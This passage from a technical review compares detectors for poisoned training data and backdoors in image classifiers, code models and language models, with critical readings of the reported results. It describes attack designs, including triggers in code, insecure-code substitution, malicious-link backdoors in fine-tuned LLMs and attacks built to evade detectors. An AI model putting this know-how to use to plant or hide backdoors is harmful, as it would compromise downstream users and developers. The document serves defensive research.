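Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, tested SPECTRE even further from its assumptions. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images, by default ten per class in this study. The attacker runs the distillation service and keeps adjusting the trigger during compression so that it survives. Liu and colleagues put equal numbers of backdoored and clean distilled images in the target class. Across four data sets, two networks and two distillation methods, SPECTRE's accuracy ranged from 20% to 100%, averaging 61%. It reached 100% in two cases, both with photographs of house numbers, and was at most 50% in all four cases with STL-10, another set of photographs.

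The theory predicts poor results in this test for two reasons. If half the class is poisoned, the covariance and fourth moments can't be used to tell which half is clean. A handful of images is also far too few to estimate a covariance matrix in dozens of dimensions, since ten centred vectors span at most nine dimensions. The top-direction filter has the first problem too, as in Tamang's experiment with a half-poisoned class, and in 11 of the 16 cases the backdoored images had lower average outlier scores than the clean ones. The study therefore shows that SPECTRE does not protect someone who buys a distilled data set, but it is little evidence about how SPECTRE performs on a class of thousands of images with a small poisoned minority.

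## Experiments on other attacks, code and language models

The top-direction filter also works well on chest X-rays, which look very different from CIFAR-10 images. In September 2026, Tamang tested it on PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of small chest X-rays labeled "normal" or "pneumonia". The attacker puts a white square in the corner of pneumonia images and labels them "normal". The AUROC of the outlier score was 0.986 when 1% of the training images carried the square, 0.940 at 5% and 0.894 at 10%. The backdoor succeeded at least 98.9% of the time at all three rates.

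As in the CIFAR-10 test, Tamang pooled the ranks from all the classes, which accounts for almost all of the decline. Even a score that ranked every poisoned image above every clean image in its class would give pooled values of 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900, nearly the same as the reported ones. In one run, the top 5% of each class, 235 images in total, included only about 73 (31%) of the 235 poisoned images. But the top 5% of the "normal" class is only about 73 images, so essentially all of those must have been poisoned. Tamang concludes that adding a clustering detector improves on the spectral one for X-rays, but this comparison mostly measures the effect of pooling.

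### Ten attacks on classes of unequal size

The filter did much worse in a broader test. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared their detector with 12 others on CIFAR-10. They kept one class at full size, shrank the other nine, and let the attacker relabel images from the small classes as the large class. All ten backdoors succeeded more than 90% of the time. The filter found an average of 43% of the poisoned images when the large class had twice as many images as each small one, and 24% when it had 100 times as many.

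Lin and colleagues attribute such declines to class statistics that the large classes dominate. The filter treats each class separately, so the formula for the spike strength may explain its decline better. If the attacker poisons 1% of the whole data set, a ratio of 2 gives 275 poisoned images out of 27,500, and these make up 5.2% of the large class. A ratio of 100 gives about 55 out of 5,450, and these make up 1.1% of a class of nearly the same size. The same shift then produces a spike about a fifth as strong, while the BBP threshold hardly changes.

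### Code models

Program code is a harder test because functions differ in length, structure and purpose. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, from October 2025, studies models that summarize Python functions in English. The attacker inserts useless code or renames variables without changing the function's behaviour, and pairs every altered function with the same false summary, which describes it as loading safely from disk. The alteration, or trigger, can be fixed (identical in every function), grammatical (varied at random) or adaptive (dependent on the surrounding code).

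The experimenters poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data and tried 28 versions of the filter against each of the nine attacks (252 combinations). Each version used between one and 50 of the top directions, took the representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5 (two pretrained code models), and removed 10% or 15% of the data. They then retrained the model and measured how often the backdoor still worked. The table gives the average success rates after filtering.

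| Directions used | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 98% | 76% | 90% |
| 10 to 50 | 11% | 82% | 92% |

The number of directions made a large difference only at 1% poison. This fits the theory, since a weak spike is likely to rank below natural differences between functions. The paper recommends using few directions when there is more poison, but the differences at 5% and 10% are smaller than the margins of error of 6 to 12 percentage points.

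Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the average success rate from 78% to 67%. Changing the representation had less consistent effects. CodeBERT did better against the fixed and grammatical triggers and CodeT5 did better against the adaptive one, but the margins of error were as large as 29 points.

Earlier studies of code usually used ten directions and removed 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had poisoned. Another setting did better in five of the nine attacks. For the grammatical trigger at 5% poison, the best setting lowered the success rate from 100% to 4%. At 10% poison, the best setting still left the trigger's success rate at 99%. The experimenters chose the best settings after seeing the results of retraining, which a defender who does not know the trigger could not do.

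The filter did best with the least poison, even though a larger poisoned share produces a stronger spike. This is probably because of the number of examples removed. Removing 10% of the data discards ten examples for every poisoned one when the poisoned share is 1%, but only one for every poisoned one when it is 10%. At a 10% share, the filter would have to remove 91% of the poison to bring the remaining share down to 1%, and every attack still succeeds at that level.

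The figures for the best settings at 5% poison imply that the filter removed about 97% of the examples with the fixed trigger. Only 0.17% of the remaining data carried that trigger, but the backdoor still worked 28% of the time. The filter removed less of the adaptive poison, about 94%, but that backdoor stopped working completely.

The paper proposes judging a filter by how clean the remaining data is, instead of by the share of poison it removes. Across all the runs, the cleanness of the remaining data had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the success of the defence, compared with only 0.31 for the share of poison removed. But for a given poisoned share, the two measures should rank the settings almost identically, so the gap between their correlations at 5% poison (0.57 and −0.05) is hard to explain. A defender also cannot compute either measure without knowing which examples the attacker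 altered.

The filter's mistakes suggest that a function's length strongly affects its representation. With 10% adaptive poison, the altered functions that the filter missed when using CodeBERT averaged 118 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 91 for those it caught. With CodeT5, the missed functions were shorter, averaging 41 tokens compared with 120. Natural differences in length, like those in the pose and background of the deer, could therefore create high-variance directions that hide the poison.

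A small test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave discouraging results. With 1% poison and 50 directions, the fixed trigger still worked every time after filtering, although only 0.08% of the remaining examples contained it. Increasing the number of directions from 10 to 50 halved the success rate of the grammatical trigger, but the same share of poison remained in both runs, so better filtering cannot explain the improvement.

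### Poisoned code without a trigger

An attacker can also poison a code generator without a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studies this attack on training examples that pair a task description with a program. The attacker leaves the description unchanged but replaces the secure program with an insecure one that does the same job, so that the model will write insecure code for similar requests.

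The training set had 1,200 examples, and the filter flagged about 120 of them regardless of how many were poisoned. With 240 poisoned examples, a random choice of 120 would catch 24 on average. The filter caught about 60 using representations from the CodeT5+ model, about 30 using those from AST-T5, and only four using those from CodeBERT.

These results are poor partly because Improta looked for the poison in the output of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the description. In a standard design, the encoder does not receive the program that the model should write. A poisoned example and its secure original then have the same representation, and Δ reflects only which tasks the attacker chose. Neither whitening nor using more directions could recover the difference between the two programs. A layer that also processes the program might work better.

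Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for known security flaws, found 149 of the 240 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 38 of the 960 clean ones. It did better than the spectral filter at every poisoning rate, but it works only if the attacker uses flaws its rules cover. The experiment measured the general quality of the generated code but not how often the poisoned models wrote insecure programs, so some of the undetected poison may have been harmless.

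### Language models

Fine-tuning adapts a trained language model to a task by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for poisoned fine-tuning data on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The triggers were odd words, a whole sentence or a biblical style of writing, and every poisoned answer ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link.

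For each example, the defender computes how one training step on it would change the weights of the model's output layer. This change is a matrix G. Let σ₁, …, σ₁₆ be its 16 largest singular values and let pⱼ be σⱼ divided by their sum. The example's score is

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

It is close to 0 when one singular value dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are equal. In the experiments, poisoned examples had higher scores.

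Unlike the detectors based on covariance, this method computes singular values from a single example, so they do not depend on how many other examples carry the trigger, and the BBP threshold does not apply. The filter found all the poisoned examples at every poisoned share from 1% to 90%, whereas a covariance detector with squared projections fails near 50%.

The main experiments covered 16 combinations of data set and attack, each with 10% poison. In all 16, the filter found every poisoned example, and none of the backdoors worked after retraining. The share of clean examples it wrongly flagged, calculated from the reported scores, was about 8–10% in WebQA and less than 1% in the other three data sets. CUBE, a detector that clusters the model's internal representations, also found nearly all the poison but discarded up to about half of the clean examples. Zhao and colleagues did not test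 the top-direction filter or SPECTRE.

The perfect detection rate may partly reflect the length of the answers. The matrix G is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each token that the model learns to predict, so a longer answer can spread the singular values more evenly. All four attacks add an invitation to click on a link, which makes every poisoned answer longer, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of length. An attack that replaced a single word of the answer would be a useful control.

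Most of these tests used far more poison than the 250-document attacks on pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. *ToxScreen* (2026), which looks for signs of poisoning in a finished language model, also poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning data in most cases. But it trained a matched clean model for every attack, so the effect of the poison can be distinguished from that of ordinary fine-tuning.

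When poisoned documents are rare, even a very low false alarm rate is a problem. The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on the equivalent of about 156 million documents. A detector that found all 250 poisoned documents and flagged 0.1% of the clean ones would produce a list of about 156,000. A developer might accept losing such a small part of the text, but could not easily find the attacker's documents in the list.

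*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) sets up a more manageable search in pretraining text. An investigator gives the model new text containing the trigger, then searches 100 poisoned and 12,800 clean training documents for those with similar internal representations. This could help trace a backdoor to its source, but only if the investigator already knows the trigger.

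Poisoned data must also survive the developer's cleaning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for estimating how much malicious text remains after web crawling and curation. They conclude that attackers could get text into pretraining data through public discussion areas on web pages. If an attacker used many such pages, the defender could not search by common source, which is one of the few ways to narrow the data enough for a spectral method.

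### Can features separate poisoned examples from clean ones?

Detectors that score representations rely on poisoned and clean examples lying in different places in feature space. For the covariance methods, the means of the two groups must also differ enough to bring θ above the BBP threshold.

According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), attackers who know the type of defence can mount successful attacks without this separation. In Lin and colleagues' tests with a class ratio of 2, the top-direction filter found only 12% and 16% of the poison from two attacks designed to evade such detectors, compared with 40–62% for seven other attacks. More data lowers the BBP threshold, but this doesn't help if the attack leaves no shift to detect.

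Khaddaj and colleagues also make a more basic objection, that natural features can act like backdoor triggers. They pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats, leaving the labels correct, and the trained model became more likely to classify other animals as cats if they wore hats. Similarly, adding antlers to images from other CIFAR-10 classes makes a model more likely to classify them as deer, although no attacker put the antlers in the training photographs.

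An attacker and an ordinary photographer could in principle produce the same data set. A detector that uses only the data must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Every defence therefore needs some assumption about the clean data or the attack. The top-direction filter relies on the assumption that the poison adds more variance than any natural group does.

Despite this argument, detection may still work in practice, because real attackers often use triggers that clean photographs would rarely contain, such as a coloured pixel in a fixed position. A defender may also want to know about the antlers, since anyone can exploit them, but removing every photograph of a deer with antlers would be a poor remedy.

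As an alternative, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it contains a red square. Let g(k) be the average output of the model on examples with the feature when exactly k other examples with it are in the training set. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such example. To estimate this for red squares in 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical detector uses a cheaper approximation.

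This assumption matches the attacker's goal more closely than separation does. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, that feature would make a better trigger. Strength also depends on the model's output rather than its internal representations, so a backdoor can be strong even if the network has merged the poisoned and clean groups. But every data set has a strongest feature, so a detector that always removes the examples containing it would discard natural examples from a clean data set. The defender still needs a way to decide whether an attack has taken place.

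### Detectors that use other signals

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents Telltale. The defender records the model's error on each training example after every pass through the data and keeps only the errors from after training has settled down. A small neural network compresses the resulting curve, and a Fourier transform breaks it into frequencies. A clustering method then flags unusual curves. The "spectrum" in this method is a set of frequencies, not the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix.

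On CIFAR-10 with four kinds of trigger, Telltale detected 97–99.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 0.23% of the clean ones. It also detected 99% of poisoned film reviews and all the poisoned photographs in an age-estimation task, which has no classes. Its lowest detection rate was 94.65%, for spoken digits, slightly below the 95.52% minimum stated in the paper's abstract.

Narcissus used the least poison of the attacks tested. It leaves the labels correct and needs to poison only 25 images, or 0.05% of the training set. Telltale flagged 24 of them, along with about 300 clean images. This is a good result for a defender who only wants to clean the data, since few images are lost. The top-direction filter found 8% of the Narcissus poison in tests by Lin and colleagues, although those tests used different class sizes.

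Gao and colleagues also ran three detectors on clean CIFAR-10 data. Telltale flagged 1.2% of the images, while two earlier methods, CT and ASSET, flagged 6.6% and 37%. They did not compare Telltale directly with the top-direction filter or SPECTRE, and they used small networks in its text experiments. Telltale also needs many passes through the data, at least 30 in these experiments, whereas pretraining usually makes one or a few passes over most of the text.

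Lin and colleagues' detector, RPP, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger tends to keep the prediction stable, so the detector flags images whose probabilities change unusually little. The defender sets the cutoff using clean images that the attacker cannot alter, and the main experiments use 100 of them.

The method comes with two guarantees. One bounds the false alarm rate by α + 1/(m + 1), where α is a rate that the defender chooses and m is the number of clean images for calibration. With α = 5% and m = 100, the bound is 6%. The other guarantees detection if adding noise lowers the probability of the attacker's class and the trigger has at least the length

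σ[Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the predicted probability of the attacker's class when the trigger is present, and p̄ is an upper bound on how often the model predicts that class for a noisy image without the trigger. ζ bounds the change in the probabilities, and Φ is the normal distribution function.

The measured false-alarm rates do not match the bound. They ranged from 5.9% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and reached 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet. The bound assumes that the calibration images and the clean images under inspection behave alike. This assumption may fail because the model has already trained on the images under inspection, which would make its predictions more stable for them than for the calibration images.

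The following averages cover Lin and colleagues' ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Class ratio | Poison found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-direction filter | 2 | 43% | 6% |
| RPP | 2 | 91% | 11% |
| Top-direction filter | 100 | 24% | 8% |
| RPP | 100 | 71% | 13% |

RPP found much more poison in both cases, but it raised more false alarms and used a trusted clean set. It is also vulnerable to attackers who know how it works. In one test against such an attacker, it found 99.7% of the poison when all classes were the same size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

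### Evidence from deployment

None of these studies ran a spectral filter on a production data set. Companies may use such filters without publishing the results, but the published evidence comes from benchmarks that the experimenters poisoned themselves. Tamang's software is meant for hospital security teams, but a pilot with healthcare organizations is left for future work. Gao and colleagues designed Telltale for companies that collect and sell training data, but tested it on public data sets.

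Experiments on federated learning also don't closely match real deployments. *SCRUB-FL* reduced the success rate of backdoors to as little as 3.88% with up to 40% malicious clients. However, it assumes that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol honestly, including when they filter their own data. A real attacker could leave the poisoned examples out of the results.

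A trial on production data would be harder to evaluate than a benchmark. A company could inspect the flagged examples and count false alarms, but it would not know how much poison the filter had missed. It could estimate this by planting harmless triggers in a copy of the data, although the estimate would apply only to attacks like the planted ones.
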